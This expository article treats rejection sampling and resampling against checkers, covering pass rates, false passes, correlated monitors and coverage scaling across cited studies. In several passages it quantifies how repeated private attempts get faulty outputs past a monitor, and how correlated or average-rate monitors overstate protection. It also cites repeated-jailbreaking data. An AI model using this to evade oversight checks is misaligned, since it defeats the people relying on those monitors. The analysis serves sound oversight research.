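# The cost of rejection sampling as a limit on passing an external checker

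## What does it mean to resample until a checker passes?

Rejection sampling means drawing outputs from a random process, testing each one, and discarding failures until one passes. Statisticians have used it since the middle of the twentieth century to produce random numbers that follow a given distribution. Developers of AI systems now apply it to language models, whose outputs also vary at random between runs, so a model may fail a test nine times and pass on the tenth. The method requires only a supply of attempts, a test and a budget, so nobody has to know why an attempt failed. This makes it a useful baseline for the oversight question of how much work it takes to get a bad output past a check just by trying again.

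### The parts and their names

A programmer asks a language model for a function that converts written dates into a standard format. The programmer has unit tests, which call the function on inputs with known answers and compare the results. The first function fails one of the tests, so the programmer deletes it and sends the same request again, repeating this until a version passes every test.

The model is the *generator*, which produces attempts. Given the same request many times, it writes some functions often and others rarely. The *base distribution* is the set of these probabilities before anyone selects among the outputs. The tests are the *checker*, a term that covers anything outside the generator that accepts, rejects or scores an output, including a program that verifies mathematical proofs, a second model that grades answers, or a monitor that watches what an AI agent does. An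 *attempt* is one complete output that goes to the checker, and the *pass rate* is the probability that the checker accepts a single attempt.

A pass rate depends on the generator, the checker and the task. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes models that answer questions about weather data, a model with 4 billion parameters passed on 31.7% of its runs and one with 27 billion passed on 55.0% under the same checking rules. The rate was far lower in an example from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), where only 2 of 500 outputs from a small Llama model obeyed the required formal grammar.

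Checkers can make two kinds of mistake. A *false pass* is an accepted attempt that lacks the property the checker is meant to test for, such as a date function that breaks on 29 February when no test tries that day. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) labelled solutions to school mathematics problems correct if the final number was right, so some solutions with flawed reasoning were labelled correct. A *wrongful rejection* is a rejected attempt that has the property. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, give the example of a fixed rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

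Using a language model as the checker removes that problem but can introduce others. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) reports on models that checked steps before execution. As the stretch under review grew from one or two steps to five or eight, the checkers' stated reasons for rejecting clean work shifted from specific errors, often imaginary, to evidence they could not confirm. These reasons are self-reported, and nobody has audited them systematically. When someone resamples, a wrongful rejection leads to another attempt, but a false pass ends the search with a bad output.

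### Four ways of using a checker

The programmer who deletes and retries is doing rejection sampling in the strict sense. The checker returns only a yes or no on each finished attempt, which is at most one bit of information, and a no has no influence on the next attempt.

In *best-of-n*, the developer draws a fixed number of attempts, n, and keeps the one the checker scores highest. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, did this with a model that answered questions by browsing the web. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the favourite of a reward model, a second network that they had trained to predict which answers people prefer. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues called the procedure "rejection sampling", and the double use of the name causes confusion, because the two procedures behave differently.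 Best-of-n has a fixed cost and always returns something, even when all 64 answers are bad. Rejection sampling returns only what has passed, and its cost has no ceiling. Best-of-n also needs nothing from the checker except the order of the scores, and picking one answer out of 64 uses at most six bits. (Pushed far enough, it can favour answers that score well and are in fact worse.)

*Guided search* uses the checker's verdicts to decide what to generate next. These verdicts may be on unfinished work. V and colleagues distinguish checkers that judge only the final outcome from those that judge each step of the reasoning, and a step-by-step checker can stop a bad attempt early. The verdicts may also come from earlier failures. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes samplers that record invalid outputs and avoid them afterwards. Our programmer is using guided search when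 they paste the failed test's error message into the next request.

The line between resampling and guided search depends on what one counts as an attempt. *Zephyrus-R1* accepts runs in which the model wrote faulty code, hit the error and repaired it. The steps within such a run form a small guided search, but the run as a whole is one attempt with one verdict.

The last use is training. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer collects accepted attempts across many tasks and trains a model on them, which changes the base distribution. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, studied agents that repair software, where standard practice discards every run whose repair fails the tests. Training only on the remaining runs improved the share of problems solved by 2.4%. Keeping the failed runs and skipping only the steps that a critic model marked as faulty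 improved it by 3.7% instead. The failed runs evidently contained useful information that strict rejection sampling discards.

| Use | What it takes from the checker | Effect on later attempts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | A yes or no on each finished attempt | None | The first attempt that passes |
| Best-of-n | The order of n scores | None | The top-scoring attempt, good or bad |
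| Guided search | Verdicts on unfinished or earlier attempts | Steers them within the same task | An attempt shaped by the verdicts |
| Training | Verdicts on many attempts at many tasks | Shifts the base distribution | A changed generator |

### What selection does to the odds

Suppose the programmer sends the date request 1,000 times, and the model writes 100 correct functions and 900 buggy ones. The tests accept 95 of the correct functions and 9 of the buggy ones, so 104 attempts pass and the pass rate is 10.4%. Of those 104 functions, 95 are correct, so a function that passes has about a 91% chance of being correct.

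This is a question about conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) is a ratio:

P(correct | accepted) = P(correct and accepted) / P(accepted)

With the numbers above that is 95/104, or about 91%. Before the tests ran, the figure was 10%.

Bayes' rule gets to the same place by a route that keeps the generator and the checker apart. Write the definition once for correct functions and once for buggy ones, then divide the first line by the second. The pass rate cancels, and what remains is a statement about odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

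odds after passing = odds before × P(accepted | correct) / P(accepted | buggy)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, the rate at which the checker accepts good attempts divided by the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Here it is 0.95/0.01, or 95. The odds before testing were 1 to 9, so the odds afterwards are 95 to 9, or 91% as before. This form makes it easy to redo the calculation for a harder task. If only one function in a hundred is correct and the tests keep the same error rates, the odds become 95 to 99, and a function that has passed is slightly more likely to be buggy than correct.

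Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) show in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that resampling sets the probability of every failing output to zero and divides the probability of every passing output by the pass rate. If one passing function was three times as common as another in the base distribution, it is therefore still three times as common among accepted outputs. For oversight, this means that if 2% of the model's functions contain a security hole that has no bearing on whether the tests pass, 2% of the accepted functions will also contain it, however many attempts the programmer discards.

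The usual measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from the base distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, weighted by how often each occurs after selection. It is measured in nats and is zero only if selection has not changed the distribution.

In a simple example, an output has a base probability of 10.4% of passing and 89.6% of failing. If a better prompt raises the pass rate to 50%, passing becomes 4.8 times as likely (logarithm 1.57) and failing 0.56 times as likely (logarithm −0.58). Half the outputs now pass and half fail, so the divergence is the average of the two logarithms, 0.49 nats. Rejection sampling keeps only the passing outputs, each 9.6 times as likely as before, so the divergence is 2.26 nats.

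Kim and colleagues show that for rejection sampling from the base distribution, the divergence equals minus the logarithm of the pass rate. They also show that, by this measure, no other way of making every output pass stays closer to the base distribution. The divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of attempts. A pass rate of one in a thousand corresponds to 6.9 nats and one in a million to 13.8, so doubling the divergence here means a thousand times as many attempts.

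### Where the method comes from and who uses it

The mathematician John von Neumann (1951), in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, described the method for early computers that needed random numbers. His simplest example uses a biased coin. Someone tosses it twice, starts over if the two tosses agree, and counts the first toss if they differ. The result is fair, but the method is at most 25% as efficient as ordinary tossing.

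Von Neumann's general method draws numbers whose frequencies follow a given curve. The machine picks a random point in a box that encloses the curve. If the point lies under the curve, the machine keeps its horizontal coordinate. Otherwise, in his words, "we reject the pair and call for a new pair". The efficiency depends on the curve's average height relative to its peak, so a curve with one tall spike wastes most of the draws. In a related example, each accepted number took about six random draws, and von Neumann acknowledged that calculating the answer directly was slightly quicker on the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers.

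Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, credit von Neumann with the first formal solution to the problem of turning samples from one distribution into a sample from another. They also proved that his sampler is close to optimal: in the worst case, no other rule for choosing among independent draws needs substantially fewer of them. Improving the attempts is therefore a more promising way to save money than selecting more cleverly among finished ones.

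Language researchers came to selection in a different way. In *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, Collins and Koo (2005) used one program to propose several grammatical analyses of a sentence and a second model to reorder them. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) divided the work the same way with large language models. They drew 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and returned the one their verifier ranked first, which improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger.

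Developers filter outputs this way when a downstream program accepts only a fixed format, and coding agents rerun tests until their changes pass. Laboratories use checkers to select large amounts of training data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical systems, describes drawing four candidate answers per question and filtering them down to about a million training examples. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that filters out code that does not work.

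*daVinci-Agency* (2026) tests the filter's effect by comparing two versions of the same model, one trained on 1,181 unfiltered recorded runs and the other on 1,181 filtered ones. Before this training, the model averaged 0.405 across a set of benchmarks. Training on unfiltered runs cut the average to 0.205, while training on filtered runs raised it slightly, to 0.421, so the filter's main effect in this experiment was to prevent a drop in performance.

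### What an attempt costs

The average number of attempts needed is one divided by the pass rate. Each attempt takes time and compute, most obviously because a model has to write it. Writing a date function takes very little of either. In *Marathoner*, however, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a strong model carry out large software changes to collect training data, and it consistently needed hours to solve each task.

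Checking also takes resources. Zhang and colleagues gave every run its own isolated machine with four processors and accepted it only if it passed all the unit tests, both for the new feature and for everything that had worked before. Von Neumann remarked of random digits that "it is more trouble to test them than to manufacture them". When the checker is a human expert, checking can easily cost more than generating all the samples.

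Resampling also takes time. A hundred five-hour attempts take about three weeks if they run one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait without changing the computing bill, but it works only if the checker can accept many submissions at once.

Other people may also see the rejected attempts. These disappear when the programmer runs the checker on their own computer, but a checker that belongs to someone else can record each rejection. A person who reads the log may notice a long run of failures, or what the failed attempts were meant to do. Cheaper computing doesn't reduce this risk.

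All four costs matter for *evasion*, which means getting an output accepted even though it has the fault the check exists to catch. A monitor that stops 999 of every 1,000 faulty outputs is a strong defence against a system with a single attempt. But if the system can try a few thousand times in private, at a fraction of a cent per attempt, the same monitor might do little more than add a small expense.

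## How many attempts does it take to pass?

A monitor that stops 999 of every 1,000 faulty outputs lets one through after 1,000 attempts on average. This calculation assumes that the pass rate stays the same from one attempt to the next and that one attempt's result doesn't affect another's. It works well for a single task, but gives badly wrong answers when applied to a collection of tasks using their average pass rate, the figure developers usually report.

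### One task with a fixed pass rate

Let p be the pass rate. The chance that the first k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the search needs another attempt exactly when that has happened. Adding up these chances for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the expected number of attempts:

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

The chance of at least one pass in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Someone who tolerates a risk δ of ending up with nothing can set this equal to 1 − δ and solve for n:

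n = ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

With a pass rate of 1%, a search takes 100 attempts on average. Half of all searches finish within 69 attempts, but 37% are still going after 100. A 95% chance of success takes 299 attempts, and a 99% chance takes 459. At this pass rate, each tenfold cut in the risk of failure adds only about 230 attempts, whereas a tenfold cut in the pass rate multiplies the number of attempts needed by about ten.

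If the searcher knows the pass rate p, earlier failures don't change the expected number of attempts remaining. At a 1% pass rate, that number is still 100 after 200 rejections. If the searcher doesn't know p, a run of failures is evidence that it is low. As a rule of thumb, n failures with no passes rule out any pass rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If generating an attempt costs g, checking it costs c, and each attempt passes with probability p, the expected cost of a pass is (g + c)/p. Suppose an attempt costs one cent to generate and four cents to check, and the pass rate is 1%. A pass then costs $5 on average, and free generation would only reduce that to $4. Running a cheap check before the expensive one helps more. If a free syntax check removes 90% of attempts, all of which would have failed the full check, the searcher pays for the full check on only a tenth of the attempts,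 and the average cost of a pass falls to $1.40.

### More than one check

If two checks are independent, their pass rates multiply, and so do the expected numbers of attempts. Three independent checks that each accept one attempt in ten need 1,000 attempts between them. Independence means that an attempt which has passed the first check is no more likely than any other to pass the second. The general rule is

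P(passes both) = P(passes first) × P(passes second | passed first)

If the two checks test for the same thing in the same way, the last factor is close to 1 and the second check adds almost nothing to the number of attempts needed.

For two checks with the same pass rate q, the chance of passing both is q² + ρq(1 − q), where ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) cites a measurement of nine language models acting as judges. The average correlation between the errors of any two was about 0.39, which made the nine worth about two independent votes. If two monitors each accept 10% of faulty outputs and their errors have that correlation, both accept about 4.5%. A faulty output then needs about 22 attempts on average to pass both, compared with 100 if the monitors were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the number to about 53.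 Treating similar monitors as independent is therefore likely to overestimate the protection by a wide margin.

Passing takes more attempts when a single attempt has to meet every requirement at once. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) describes this problem in models that generate scientific hypotheses, which have to find the right inspiration and then develop it correctly. If either step is unlikely to succeed, the pass rate can be near zero, and even a large number of samples may all fail. Meeting two one-in-ten requirements in the same attempt takes 100 attempts on average, compared with about 20 if each can be met separately.

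### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Developers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and report its *coverage*, or pass@n, the share of tasks on which at least one of n attempts is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage over enough attempts to show how it changes with n. They used five benchmarks: two of mathematics word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 real issues from open-source software projects. On the first four, they drew 10,000 independent attempts per problem from the same prompt. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is an entire run of a coding agent, they drew 250.

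Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Gemma-2B, a small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt with either of two stronger models, at less than a third of the cost. These models are long outdated, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the released data.

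The checkers in this experiment also made mistakes. On 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct. The 1/p law also covers these wrongful rejections. A checker that rejects half of all good attempts halves their pass rate, so it takes twice as many attempts to get a good one accepted.

The growth of coverage fits the law less well. Gemma-2B had an average pass rate of 0.02%. If every problem had that pass rate, 10,000 attempts at each would have solved about 86% of them, but the actual figure was 7.1%. The model made 1.4 million attempts across the benchmark's 140 problems. Only a few hundred were correct, all on the same ten problems, so the average pass rate described none of the problems well.

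### Why coverage climbs so slowly

This happens because each task has its own pass rate. For example, a benchmark with four equally large groups of tasks, whose pass rates are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, has an average pass rate of 2.8%. The table compares this benchmark with one where every task has a pass rate of 2.8%.

| Attempts per task | Coverage, every task at 2.8% | Coverage, four groups |
|---|---|---|
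| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 90.8% |

In the mixed benchmark, each tenfold increase in attempts solves most of the remaining problems in one group and some in the next, so coverage rises by roughly 25 points. Brown and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which coverage often grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, n. They modelled coverage as exp(an^b), where a and b are fitted constants, although the fit was poor for some models on formal proofs.

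On a single task with pass rate p, the chance of still having no success after n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over tasks, this chance can instead follow a power law, shrinking in proportion to n^−b for some constant b. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens when the density of tasks with pass rate p behaves like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero and, under mild conditions, only then. Easy tasks are usually solved within the first few attempts, and after that the average depends on how many very hard tasks there are.

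They checked the account against Brown and colleagues' record of the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and against data from repeated jailbreaking on 159 prompts. In repeated jailbreaking, an attacker keeps varying a harmful request until a model complies. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the simple law predicts. The averages followed power laws in most cases. An exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every prompt within the sampling budget. It had no very hard prompts to slow the average down, so its coverage rose faster than any power law.

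Using the average pass rate for every task can overstate coverage but never understate it. Both Bay and Yearick and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) trace this to Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. The error from assuming one shared pass rate can be large even with few attempts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examines how often 16 models solve 99 coding problems on all five runs. Assuming one shared pass rate missed the true share by about 34 percentage points. An estimate that let the pass rate vary between problems came within about 2.3 points, using only two runs per problem.

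### When the expected number of attempts is infinite

The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe how difficulty varies across tasks. It covers pass rates from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its density at pass rate p is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). When a is small, many tasks have pass rates close to zero.

Someone picks a task at random from such a collection and retries until it passes. The expected number of attempts is the average of 1/p over the distribution, and the integral works out to

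E[attempts] = (a + b − 1)/(a − 1), if a is greater than 1

If a is 1 or less, the integral diverges, so the expected number of attempts is infinite. Each collection below has an average pass rate of 1%.

| Distribution of pass rates | Expected attempts per task |
|---|---|
| Every task at exactly 1% | 100 |
| Beta(10, 990) | 111 |
| Beta(2, 198) | 199 |
| Beta(1.1, 108.9) | 1,090 |
| Beta(1, 99) | infinite |

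The average number of attempts can be infinite even when every task has a pass rate above zero and will therefore pass eventually. With a = 1, tasks that are ten times harder are about a tenth as common and take ten times as many attempts. Each tenfold step in difficulty therefore adds the same amount to the average, and the number of steps is unlimited. A real collection has a finite number of tasks, so its average is finite unless some task has a pass rate of zero. But a handful of the hardest tasks will account for most of the attempts, and a larger sample of tasks will tend to have a higher average.

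If success rates across tasks follow a Beta distribution, the share of tasks still unsolved after a large number of attempts, n, falls in proportion to n^−a, so halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, as Bay and Yearick point out. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimated a at 0.34 for a small Llama model on a set of programming exercises and at 0.12 for the DeepSeek agent on SWE-bench Lite. Halving the unsolved share therefore takes nearly 8 times as many attempts for the Llama model and more than 300 times as many for the DeepSeek agent.

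Forecasts of coverage at large budgets deserve some suspicion for the same reason. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that telling a 25% task from a 75% one gives almost no information about coverage after many attempts, and recommends using the sampling budget on the hardest problems. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, where p is a problem's pass rate, however many problems the benchmark contains. Distributions of pass rates that share all these averages can still differ near zero, which is the region that matters most for coverage at large budgets. If a safety tester has tried each harmful prompt 100 times, any estimate of what a million tries would achieve therefore depends partly on the curve the tester chose to fit.

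### Whether the attempts are independent

The 1/p law also requires that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. *UpSkill* (2026) warns that repeating an identical prompt with fixed settings can produce strongly correlated attempts, especially when sampling is nearly deterministic. It suggests counting k attempts as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, as a rough guide. At a correlation ρ of 0.1, 100 attempts would count as about nine.

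Bay and Yearick measured the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. In Brown and colleagues' mathematics data, it was 0.4 to 0.6 when pooled across the benchmark. This came entirely from shared difficulty, since both attempts tend to fail if the problem is hard. To isolate any further dependence, they took another small Llama model that had made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems in five separate sessions, and looked at how much a problem's success rate varied between sessions. The remaining correlation was about 0.0007, so attempts at the same problem behaved almost exactly like independent draws. Bay and Yearick also show that the discount formula is exact for estimating a model's average accuracy but not for coverage, which has no such ceiling.

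The warning and the measurement are compatible because the model in the second dataset sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which keeps outputs varied. Near a temperature of zero, a model writes almost the same thing every time, so the pass rate on each task moves towards either 0, where retrying is useless, or 1, where it is unnecessary. An operator who controls the sampling settings can therefore make resampling much less effective by lowering the temperature, at least if the system cannot vary its own prompts.

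Coverage also helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt. In the same 500-problem data, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. More attempts only make the vote more likely to select the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. Brown and colleagues had found the same gap on competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the largest gain from voting or a reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

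### Spreading attempts over many tasks

A searcher with many tasks and a limited budget can pass more of them by moving on after a failed attempt. Meir and colleagues compare two policies. *Solve-to-completion* repeats each task until it passes before starting the next. *Reset-and-Discard* gives every task one attempt, removes those that passed, and repeats this with the rest.

Reset-and-Discard works because, when the pass rate is unknown, each failure is evidence that a task is hard. If pass rates follow a Beta distribution, a task that has failed n times passes on its next attempt with probability a/(a + b + n). For Beta(1, 99), that is 1% for a fresh task, 0.5% after 100 failures and 0.1% after 900, so a fresh task is always more likely to pass. Meir and colleagues proved that a single attempt per round is the best choice for any spread of difficulty. When a is below 1, the number of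 tasks solved by solve-to-completion grows only in proportion to the budget raised to the power a. Reset-and-Discard solves tasks at a steady rate as long as fresh ones remain.

They tested this by replaying Brown and colleagues' SWE-bench Lite attempts in different orders, leaving out the issues with unreliable tests. To solve 10% of the remaining 266 issues, solve-to-completion needed 6,448 attempts on average and Reset-and-Discard needed 182. For 25%, the figures were 16,165 and 922. Across the whole range they tested, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts, and the saving in money was slightly larger. The advantage remains when the checker makes mistakes, provided its false-pass and wrongful-rejection rates add up to less than 1.

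Putting off the hard tasks saves attempts only if some tasks can be left unsolved. With a large enough budget, both policies reach the same coverage. The same applies to evasion. A system that wants one particular faulty output accepted must make as many attempts as that output requires, while a system that would be satisfied with any of a thousand can try each once and take whichever passes. The number of attempts the second system needs depends on the easiest cases, so a monitor's average rejection rate may be a poor measure of how well it protects against a system with that much choice.

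### Targets other than passing

Sometimes the searcher also wants the accepted outputs to follow a particular distribution, such as that of a different, trusted model. The number of draws needed then depends on the *density ratio*, which is how much more common an output is in the target distribution than in the base distribution. Let M be the largest such ratio. Von Neumann's method accepts each draw with a probability equal to its ratio divided by M, so the overall acceptance rate is 1/M and the expected number of draws is M. Block and Polyanskiy show that M ln(1/δ) draws are enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

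The 1/p law is the special case where any passing output will do. Each passing output then becomes 1/p times as common as before, so M equals 1/p. Other targets can take far more attempts. If one output in 10,000 has a certain style and the target requires that style in one output in five, M is at least 2,000.

Approximating the target may take far fewer draws than matching it exactly. Suppose 99% of the target consists of outputs with ratios of at most 10, and the other 1% consists of outputs with a ratio of a million. Matching the target exactly takes a million draws on average. Leaving out the 1% reduces that to about ten, and the result differs from the target by only one percentage point in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

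Block and Polyanskiy calculate how many draws suffice for an error of ε when M is unknown or infinite. If only the KL divergence D is known, the number grows roughly as e^(D/ε), so halving the error squares the number of draws. If the chi-squared divergence, which gives large ratios more weight, is bounded, halving the error only doubles the number of draws.

The proof that von Neumann's sampler is close to optimal depends on the fact that choosing one output from n draws cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it was. An output with a base probability of one in a billion therefore has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen from a million draws, even with a perfect checker. If the base probability is zero, no number of draws will produce the output.

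In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, and Brown and colleagues note that such a model would solve every problem if given unlimited attempts. Common settings remove that guarantee. In their programming experiments, they sampled each token (a word or piece of a word) from only the most likely options, which together made up 95% of the probability, and cut each answer off at 1,024 tokens. A correct program that needed an excluded token or more space had zero probability of being generated.

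All eight Pythia models failed every programming problem in the benchmark, with 10,000 attempts at each. By the 3/n rule, this puts the pass rate on any given problem below about 0.03%. We can't tell from these failures whether the problems were impossible for the models or just very hard, so another million attempts might have produced a solution.

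## What gets through when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers?

How often an accepted attempt is wrong depends on three rates: the share of attempts that are correct (c), the probability that the checker accepts a correct attempt (the true-accept rate, t), and the probability that it accepts an incorrect one (the false-accept rate, f). On a single task, none of these changes with the number of attempts, so making more attempts raises the chance that at least one is accepted but doesn't make an accepted attempt more likely to be correct.

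### The accuracy ceiling

An attempt is correct and passes with probability ct, and is incorrect and passes with probability (1 − c)f. The calculation used earlier for the date functions then gives the share of accepted outputs that are correct:

P(correct | accepted) = ct / (ct + (1 − c)f)

and, by the 1/p law, a pass takes 1/(ct + (1 − c)f) attempts on average. The table applies both formulas to a checker that accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones.

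| Single attempts that are correct | Average attempts per pass | Passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 95% |
| 20% | 4.3 | 83% |
| 2% | 14.7 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 19.6 | 2% |

More attempts cannot raise accuracy above the figure in the last column. At c = 2%, someone who makes a million attempts will almost certainly get a pass, but it will have only a 28% chance of being correct. The middle column also has a limit, because wrong attempts pass one time in 20. Even on a task the generator cannot do at all, the search ends after 20 attempts on average, always with a false pass, so the task looks much easier than it is.

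Raising the share of passes that are correct takes a better checker or a better generator. For 99% of passes to be correct at c = 2%, the checker could accept only about one in 5,000 wrong attempts, and a pass would then take 52 attempts instead of 15. As a rough rule, most passes are correct only if the checker accepts wrong attempts less often than the generator produces right ones.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) analyse this procedure in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, where they call it "accept-if-correct". Their theorem implies that the gain in accuracy over a single unchecked attempt is c(1 − c)(t − f) divided by the pass rate. At c = 20%, the gain is 63 percentage points. If t equals f, the checker accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and the gain is zero no matter how many answers it rejects.

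### Weak models and short tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with unit tests. Other researchers had published extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. A false pass was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

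They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They removed tasks where the two sets of tests contradicted each other or the extended tests were broken, which left 150 tasks on HumanEval+ and 321 on MBPP+. For each model, they calculated how often a passing program was correct, which is the accuracy that model would reach with unlimited attempts.

Models with less accurate single attempts had lower ceilings, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Many of the weaker models had a ceiling below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

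Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that pass only because the tests have gaps. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption. If the tests accept the same share of every model's wrong programs, then a model that writes more wrong programs will have a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. The straight line is therefore not evidence that weaker models make errors that are harder to catch.

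Tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. On nearly half of the HumanEval+ tasks and two fifths of the MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. One task was to find the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also truncated every number to an integer. The program passed because the original tests used only integers. False passes were also less readable than correct programs. For example, they followed an instruction about naming variables less often.

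The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any generator whose checker sometimes accepts wrong answers.

### Why later passes are worse

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a false pass does harm. A correct program earned one point, a false pass lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a task with no pass within K attempts scored zero. Extra attempts carried no penalty. They replayed 200 stored programs per task in 1,000 random orders and averaged the score for every K up to 200. When a false pass lost four points, the best K was five or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best K was zero, so it was better not to use the model.

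The limit on attempts comes from running the same policy on many tasks of different difficulty. As with coverage, the easy tasks drop out early, and a larger share of the passes on the remaining hard tasks is false. On a single task with free attempts, either every attempt would be worth making or none would, because a pass is as likely to be correct on the hundredth attempt as on the first.

Their appendix has a simple model of this, with figures estimated from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, and Llama solves these on 87% of attempts. The other 42% are hard, and Llama solves these on 13% of attempts. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. Working through the attempts in order gives the following.

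| Attempt | Easy tasks among those with no pass yet | Passes on this attempt that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 38% |

At every attempt, 96% of passes on easy tasks and 37% of passes on hard tasks are correct. The last column falls only because more of the later passes come from hard tasks. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct pass does good, an attempt is worthwhile as long as more than half of its passes are correct, so the best K is 2. If a false pass does twice as much harm, more than two thirds must be correct, and the best K is 1. At ten times the harm, more than 91% must be correct, and even the first attempt falls short of that.

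Accuracy falls much faster for some models than for others. As K grew, false passes became much more common for Llama 3.1 70B but increased gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, for which the best K at low costs was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Current coding agents work on much larger tasks, but false passes are still common. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and its tests come from the developers' own fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed these tests, all submitted by the 30 top-ranked agents. A language model wrote tests for relevant lines that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and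 added tests to reject them.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. One issue concerned how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password got through.

The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under stronger tests. If those tests are right, 37.8% of its patches were wrong, and the original tests had accepted 44% of those. If an agent were right on only 20% of its attempts and the tests accepted wrong patches at the same rate, only 36% of the patches that passed would be correct.

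Stronger tests can also reject correct solutions. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that 53 of the 500 tasks initially had new tests tied to details of the reference solution. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be valid. In another study in the review, researchers compared 877 passing patches with the reference solutions and found suspicious differences in behaviour in 260. They inspected 77 of these by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't settle the other 51. For much real software, then, f is hard to measure because nobody has written down exactly what the program should do.

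Agents often have no developer-written tests for a new issue, so they write their own. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 issues in which 22% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests, and 33% of the GPT-4o ones, failed the official tests, which the models had not seen. When the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, each had a net gain of 22 passes, but false passes accounted for 14 of these for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o.

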